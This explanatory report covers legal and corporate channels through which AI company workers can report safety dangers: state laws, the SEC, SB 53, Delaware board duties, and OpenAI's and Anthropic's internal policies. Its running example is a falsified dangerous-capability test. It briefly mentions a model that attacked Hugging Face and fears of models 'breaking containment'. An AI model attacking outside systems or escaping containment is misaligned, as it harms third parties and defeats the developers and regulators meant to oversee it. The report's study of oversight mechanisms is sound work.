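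New York's and Illinois's general employment laws may be more useful to an individual worker than their AI laws. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects people who report an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity breaks no rule. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Since 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report similar dangers to government agencies in good faith. Neither law requires a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

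New York normally protects workers who report to a public body only if they first made a good-faith effort to tell their employer. This condition could hurt the engineer, because telling the employer would alert whoever changed the score. Workers can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe that telling a supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An engineer in a New York office would therefore want to write down, before reporting, why the logs were at risk.

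### What the SEC can receive and share

The SEC can investigate an AI company that misleads investors, including a private company that sells shares. Suppose the engineer's company told investors that its model had passed every dangerous-capability test, when it had passed only because someone falsified the score. That statement could violate securities law if a reasonable investor would have considered it important.

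The SEC would have nothing to investigate if the company had told investors the truth, however dangerous the model was. An AI worker who reports to the SEC therefore has to describe what the company told investors as well as what happened in the laboratory.

Reporting to the SEC has advantages when the concern involves a possible violation of securities law. The SEC forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it about such violations. In 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had done this. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects in a successful case, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Someone who wants to remain anonymous and still claim an award needs a lawyer to submit the report.

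Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC must generally keep confidential anything that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity. It may have to disclose such information to a defendant in a public proceeding. It may also share it with certain other bodies if it decides that this is necessary to carry out securities law and protect investors:

- the US Department of Justice
- appropriate federal and state regulators, and self-regulatory bodies in the financial industry
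- the board that oversees company auditors
- a state attorney general, in connection with a criminal investigation
- foreign securities regulators and law enforcement agencies

The American recipients must protect the information as the SEC does. Foreign ones have to give assurances of confidentiality that the SEC considers appropriate.

This rule protects the reporter much better than SB 53's sharing clause, because it still applies after the information is shared. But it is a poor way to get a warning about an AI danger to someone who can deal with it. The SEC must be acting to protect investors when it shares, and the main risk from the engineer's model is to people who may own no shares. Bonta's suit against OpenAI is a civil case, so the SEC could not use the provision for state attorneys general to send him identifying information for that suit. It could still share material that would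 not expose the source. An engineer who wants both authorities to know would do better to report to each separately, with a lawyer's help.

### Bills in Congress and a voluntary accord

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. It would cover employees, former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and protect three kinds of report:

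- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Workers could report AI dangers to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people with authority inside the company. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and sue if the department took too long to decide.

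The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. It would not protect a warning about harm that could happen only under speculative or improbable conditions.

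A statement that the race to superintelligence will end badly would probably not meet this standard. A report that a named model can help with a biological weapon, and that the company plans to release it in 13 weeks, would have a good chance of meeting it. A report about the altered test is harder to judge, because nobody yet knows whether the change hid anything. Under the bill, it also matters whether the company failed to respond, so an engineer might need to show that someone in charge knew about the problem.

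Neither the bill nor a related amendment to the annual defence bill had become law by early December 2026. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Some members of Congress want a broader federal law on AI. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would require developers of leading models to disclose risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. For three years after taking effect, it would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As of December, nobody had formally introduced it (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)).

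The draft's effect on whistleblowers would depend on how courts read the word "specifically". The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois would probably remain in force because they apply to every industry. SB 53 is an AI law, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If its whistleblower chapter were preempted and Congress did not replace it, covered employees in California would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that involve no violation of law.

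The accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. Breaking it is not in itself illegal, so statutes that protect only reports of legal violations do not protect an employee who reports that a company broke it. The accord could still gain legal force indirectly. A company that copied its commitments into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 would have to comply with them, and the SEC could investigate a company that falsely told investors it was keeping them.

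### How broad the standard should be

If a law protects only reports of violations, workers have to make legal judgments that even specialists find difficult. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, could not say with confidence whether SB 53 required a report of the Hugging Face attack. An engineer who saw the same attack from inside would have had less time and no legal training. Most of these laws require only a reasonable belief, but a frightened employee may not want to risk their career on what a judge will later find reasonable. Under a standard based on danger, the engineer would instead judge what the model can do, which they understand.

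Freedom to report AI dangers to authorities also matters before the rules catch up, because an authority can't recommend a new rule about a danger nobody was free to report. California's legislators wrote SB 53 in 2025 with serious harm in mind, and within a year they faced an attack by a model that had never been on sale.

One reasonable objection from companies is that a detailed report on an unreleased model may reveal trade secrets by describing how the model works. A worker who goes to an authority reveals far less than one who goes to the press, and both SB 53 and the Dodd-Frank Act restrict what the authority may publish. The worker may be taking a greater risk than the company, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for reporting a suspected violation of law. SB 53 stops a developer from using a contract or policy to prevent a protected report, but a state cannot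 grant immunity from a federal trade-secret claim. A broader standard, covering dangers that break no law, would therefore need a matching change in federal law to be safe for workers to use.

Keeping reports secure is more difficult. A report might explain how a model got around its safeguards, or include the model's instructions for making a toxin, and it could be stolen from any office that receives a copy. SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict access to companies' reports about internal use to staff who need to know. It has no equally explicit rule for an employee's report to the attorney general, which may contain the same information. The employee can reduce the danger by sending the model's scores without its answers. An authority that needs the answers can inspect them where they are stored.

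The last objection is that a word as loose as "danger" will bring in unfounded reports, including some from people who expect to be fired and want legal protection first. Suppose a broad standard raised the number of reports the attorney general receives from 20 a year to 100, and all 80 extra reports were baseless. With the reading times and error rates assumed earlier for triage, reading them would take about 13 hours and following up four false alarms would take another 16, which is less than one week's work for one person. But a thousand baseless reports would take about 12 times as long, and any that needed an expert to examine a model could take weeks each.

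Companies would face a larger burden if every report led to a demand for records, but protecting someone who reports a danger does not oblige an authority to act on the report. A legislature could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger, let the authority ask questions on modest evidence, and still require proof of a violation before penalizing anyone. California instead protects a small group of employees who report enormous dangers, and its only penalties under SB 53 are for breaches of the Act. If the engineer is right about a model that the company released openly and in line with its own rules, the attorney general can receive the report, keep it from the public and pass it to the federal government. To stop the release, however, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that it was a public nuisance.

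## Taking a report to a company's board

California's attorney general would need a court to stop the release of the engineer's model, but the developer's board could stop it the same day without showing that anyone broke the law. Directors can also order staff to preserve the test log, hire an expert to read it and remove the person who changed it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, even a single director may inspect company records for a purpose related to their duties. Stopping a release normally takes a majority, so telling only one sympathetic director may not be enough.

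Directors may also decide to do nothing. They owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders, who could lose a great deal from a delay. They meet a few times a year, and most of what they know comes from the executives they supervise. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so directors have little reason to double-check good news. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

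OpenAI's board acted on information from insiders in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Sam Altman of dishonesty. The board dismissed Altman, then agreed to reinstate him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm's review later found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, so this is not an example of a safety report. But it does show that a board may be unable to enforce a decision against a popular executive.

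### Direct reports and summaries

A direct report reaches at least one director who is not part of management, in the reporter's own words. With a summarised report, a manager first decides what it means and how much of it the directors need. An engineer might write that somebody changed a score from 62 to 41 on the evening after a release meeting. The board might see only a line in a quarterly slide that reads "one concern about evaluation records, reviewed and closed". That line might be accurate, but no director would think to ask for the evaluation log after reading it.

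A summary protects the engineer better because it leaves out details that only five people know. One director can read the full report while the others see a version without the date, so the board gets the facts without spreading those details.

### Complaints about accounting

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 covers the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee a listed company's accounts. The rule that implements it (eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*) requires the committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and for letting employees submit concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them.

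The rule doesn't cover AI safety, though it would be a good model for doing so. A falsified test of a model's dangerous capabilities is not an accounting matter, even if the company later describes the result to investors. A company may open the same channel to safety reports, but the rule doesn't require it.

The rule also lets the committee do very little about a complaint. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act nor the rules told audit committees what they had to do with the complaints they received.

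### Lawyers who must report up

Section 307 of the same Act requires some lawyers to take evidence of wrongdoing to the board. The SEC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), applies to lawyers who represent a company before the SEC, including those who advise on documents it files there. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a "material violation" must proceed as follows:

1. Report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive.
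2. The chief legal officer looks into it and tells the lawyer the outcome.
3. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, report it to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the full board.

A lawyer who reasonably believes the first step would be futile may go straight to the directors. The company can instead set up a special committee of at least three directors to receive such reports.

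A material violation includes a breach of securities law, a breach of duty to the company, or a "similar" violation of any federal or state law. Making a false safety statement in breach of SB 53 might count, but releasing a dangerous model within the rules would not. Only the lawyers have this duty. An engineer who tells a company lawyer about the altered test may start the procedure, but the lawyer represents the company, and the engineer has no right to hear what happened.

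### What Delaware directors have to know about

Delaware's courts have gone further on safety. They start from the rule that directors act in bad faith if they never try to set up a system for learning about the company's main legal risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results. Managers had received such results for years. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court let the case go ahead because following regulations did not mean the board had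 made its own effort to monitor food safety, the company's most important risk.

In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on a lawsuit that Boeing stockholders brought after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that management raised safety with the board only when it chose to, and that employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the board that the aircraft was safe. The court allowed the stockholders to sue the directors both for having no proper system for overseeing safety and for ignoring the warning from the first crash.

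Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety or a related field, and to create an ombudsperson programme for employees. Neither case went to trial, so the decisions establish what stockholders have to allege but don't establish that these directors were liable.

A channel to the board might not have prevented the second crash. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, told Congress that he had warned of chaotic production before the first crash and had written to the board in February 2019, weeks before the second. His letter reached the board directly but did not get the factory shut down. Investigators blamed the crashes mainly on flight-control software rather than the factory problems he described.

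Model safety is as central to an AI developer's business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's, so the developer's board would be unwise to assume that these cases don't apply to it. The argument is weakened by the fact that Delaware judges expect more of directors on legal compliance than on ordinary business risk. SB 53 partly addresses this weakness, because a large frontier developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework. Only stockholders can bring such a case, usually after the harm has happened, so the engineer can't use one to make a board read a report. Any damages go to the company.

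### Which duties apply to Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors but not from the rule on audit committees.

| Duty | Does it apply to Anthropic? | What it omits for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee's complaint procedures (section 301) | Yes, since the listing | Anything other than accounting and auditing |
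| Lawyers' duty to report up (section 307) | Yes, since it filed to go public on 26 October at the latest | Dangers that break no law, and reports by anyone who isn't a lawyer |
| Directors' duty to oversee critical risks (Delaware) | Yes, and it did before the listing | Any right for employees to reach the board |

A newly listed company has a year to make its audit committee fully independent. Only one member has to meet the independence test for the first 90 days, and a majority must meet it for the rest of the year. The company gets no such grace period for its complaint procedures.

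The listing gave Anthropic's staff another protection, Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which forbids listed companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. It would protect an engineer who reasonably believed that Anthropic had given investors a false test result, but not an engineer whose only concern was that the model was dangerous.

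Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives a director a legal basis for delaying a profitable release. Under Delaware law, though, the public can't sue to force a delay. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can, or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

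### SB 53's internal channel

California's law comes closer to what the engineer needs. Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, every large frontier developer must have a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from covered employees. They can use it for the same two kinds of concern that they can take to the attorney general, and need only believe in good faith that their information points to one. The developer has to do three things with a report:

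- Update the reporter every month on the investigation and on any action taken.
- Share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.
- Leave out of that sharing any officer or director whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

Sending monthly updates to an anonymous reporter requires a two-way inbox or a similar channel. If an update doesn't arrive by its due date, the engineer also knows that something has gone wrong.

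Quarterly sharing is too slow for an urgent danger. A report that arrives the day after a quarterly update could wait 13 weeks for the next one, and the average wait would be about six and a half weeks. If the release is 13 weeks away, directors could first read about the altered test on the day the model comes out. The Act doesn't specify whether directors must see the full report or only a summary, though the word "disclosures" suggests the full report.

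The exclusion of accused people is narrower than it looks. It covers officers and directors, so it may not cover a head of testing who is neither. It restricts only who receives the quarterly reports and does not stop an accused executive from supervising the investigation. It also applies only if the reporter accuses a particular person. If an engineer writes that somebody changed the score without saying who, the executive who changed it would still receive the report.

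A covered employee who skips this process and writes to a director takes a legal risk. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reports to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention directors. A court might well include them, because the board has authority over everyone at the company, but the employee would be relying on that interpretation. Reports to compliance staff may also be unprotected, because compliance staff may not count as covered employees if their work doesn't involve critical safety incidents.

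SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to a developer whose internal reporting process is missing or useless. An employee could sue the developer over this and recover legal fees, but would have to give up anonymity.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Staff can report either one to the Compliance team, or do so anonymously through an "Integrity Line" that Compliance runs.

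When OpenAI receives a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the allegations are serious, it "may" notify the board's Audit Committee. When the report is about a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The reviewers can conclude that this is the case, or pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

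The altered test could be a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its own safety framework, as a safety concern, and it treats an intentional violation of its policies on safe testing as misconduct. An OpenAI engineer should report the change as possible misconduct and explain the danger in the same report. Otherwise Compliance might find that the right executives had approved the release and never ask who had changed the figure they relied on.

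The Safety and Security Committee would be the best recipient. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. But AIWI found no direct path to it for an employee who disagrees with how Compliance has handled a report. OpenAI's policy also did not expressly commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders, all of which are relevant to SB 53. OpenAI may do these things in practice. AIWI still considered the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published.

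Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists three channels for staff: an alert system for emergencies involving harmful use of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that policy, since revised, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive. The company promised to investigate them, have the officer update the board on substantial cases and general trends, and send reports about the officer's own conduct to at least one director.

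The anonymous channel may be too narrow. The hub describes it as covering one of Anthropic's two frameworks, but only the other, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53, assesses whether models could help with cyberattacks. A report of an altered biology test would therefore belong in the channel, but a report of an altered hacking test might not, although SB 53 requires an anonymous route for both. AIWI also found it unclear how Anthropic's published policy on such reports related to its policies for other violations.

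Anthropic's directors regularly receive one safety document, a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Management writes the report, so an altered score could go unnoticed, although outside reviewers also examine it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, also receives the Risk Reports. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, while a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The Trust could replace directors who ignored a serious report, but it can't itself stop a release. Anthropic's list of channels doesn't include the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

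| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives an anonymous report? | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy |
| Who investigates? | An assigned team for misconduct; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | The company, under the 2025 policy |
| When do directors hear of it? | When Compliance or senior staff think it appropriate | In regular updates on substantial cases, under the 2025 policy |
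| What outcome data does it publish? | None | None |

SB 53's quarterly sharing applies to both companies, whatever their own policies promise.

### The other developers

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on openness about their reporting systems. All six, including xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, disclosed that they had a policy, but AIWI counted only OpenAI's as public. None published figures on how many reports it received or what came of them. Other companies do publish such statistics, including 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study.

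In November 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private (Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025)). The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Alibaba tells employees in its code of ethics to report to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The code covers violations of law and company policy, so a danger that involves neither may not qualify.

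Even staff who can read an unpublished reporting policy may be unable to do so without their employer finding out. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee had taken the training on internal reporting. If the policy is published, an employee can read it at home without anyone at work knowing.

Developers' safety frameworks don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check management's account before the board relied on it. The scores measure what companies have written down, so some may do better in practice. Most could improve by copying their peers, since a company that adopted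 the best existing governance commitment on each point would score 75%.

### When the accused is an executive

Suppose the file's history shows that the chief scientist's account changed the score from 62 to 41. Somebody else might have used the account, so a careful engineer would want to describe the record without accusing anyone. But under SB 53, the chief scientist stays on the list of recipients unless the report alleges wrongdoing by an officer. The engineer should therefore write that the record suggests wrongdoing by the chief scientist, give other possible explanations, and ask the company not to share the report with the chief scientist.

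If a lawyer advises that it is safe enough, the engineer could also send the report to a director who doesn't work for the company and had no part in the release, such as the chair of the audit committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive is a director and the president chairs the board, so a close colleague of the accused might open a letter addressed just to "the board".

The director should first secure the evidence by having someone outside the chief scientist's chain of command copy the records of every dangerous-capability test, so that the request doesn't reveal which test is in question. The board should temporarily take the release decision away from the chief scientist, and hire a lawyer and a technical expert who report only to the outside directors. The expert needs about a day to read the 21 disputed answers. The chief scientist then gets a chance to explain. A board that wanted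 the truth could probably have it within a week, while a regulator might still be drafting its first request.

The company can't easily hide its source from an executive who knows that only five people ran the test. The directors can at least tell the chief scientist in writing not to look for the reporter, and require their own approval for any dismissal or poor review on that team over the next year. These measures would also protect the four colleagues who didn't make the report.

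### Going to the board before a regulator

An earlier report to the board can strengthen a later one to a regulator. It puts the company on notice, which also makes a retaliation claim easier to prove. The board's reply is useful evidence because a regulator can compare it with the log. New York's law normally requires people to report internally first. The SEC rewards doing so by treating a report it receives within 120 days of the internal one as if it had been made on the earlier date.

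Taking a report to the board does harm if it warns the accused before anyone has secured the records. It can also slow the regulator down. If the company's lawyers conduct the investigation, their interview notes will usually be privileged, and AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out claiming privilege over discussions of reports. The regulator could still get the log, but would have to repeat the interviews with witnesses who had already rehearsed their answers. And if the board already has a report from a team of five, a regulator's letter about the same test will confirm that one of them has gone outside the company. Employees may be more afraid to do that since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the real reasons for the dismissals.

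The choice between the board and a regulator depends mainly on who controls the evidence and whether the directors are implicated. If the outside directors had no part in the decision and can secure the log, the board is the faster route, and sometimes the only one fast enough. If they approved the release knowing about the change, or if the accused would hear of the report first, the engineer should start with a regulator. An engineer who can't tell which situation applies may report to both on the same day.

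Anyone who starts with the board should also decide when to stop waiting. If the release is 13 weeks away and a regulator would need six weeks, the engineer can give the board seven weeks at most. The first monthly update under SB 53 should arrive after about four weeks. If the only news in it is that the matter is under review, the engineer still has three weeks to find out whether anyone has read the log and to prepare the report to the attorney general.
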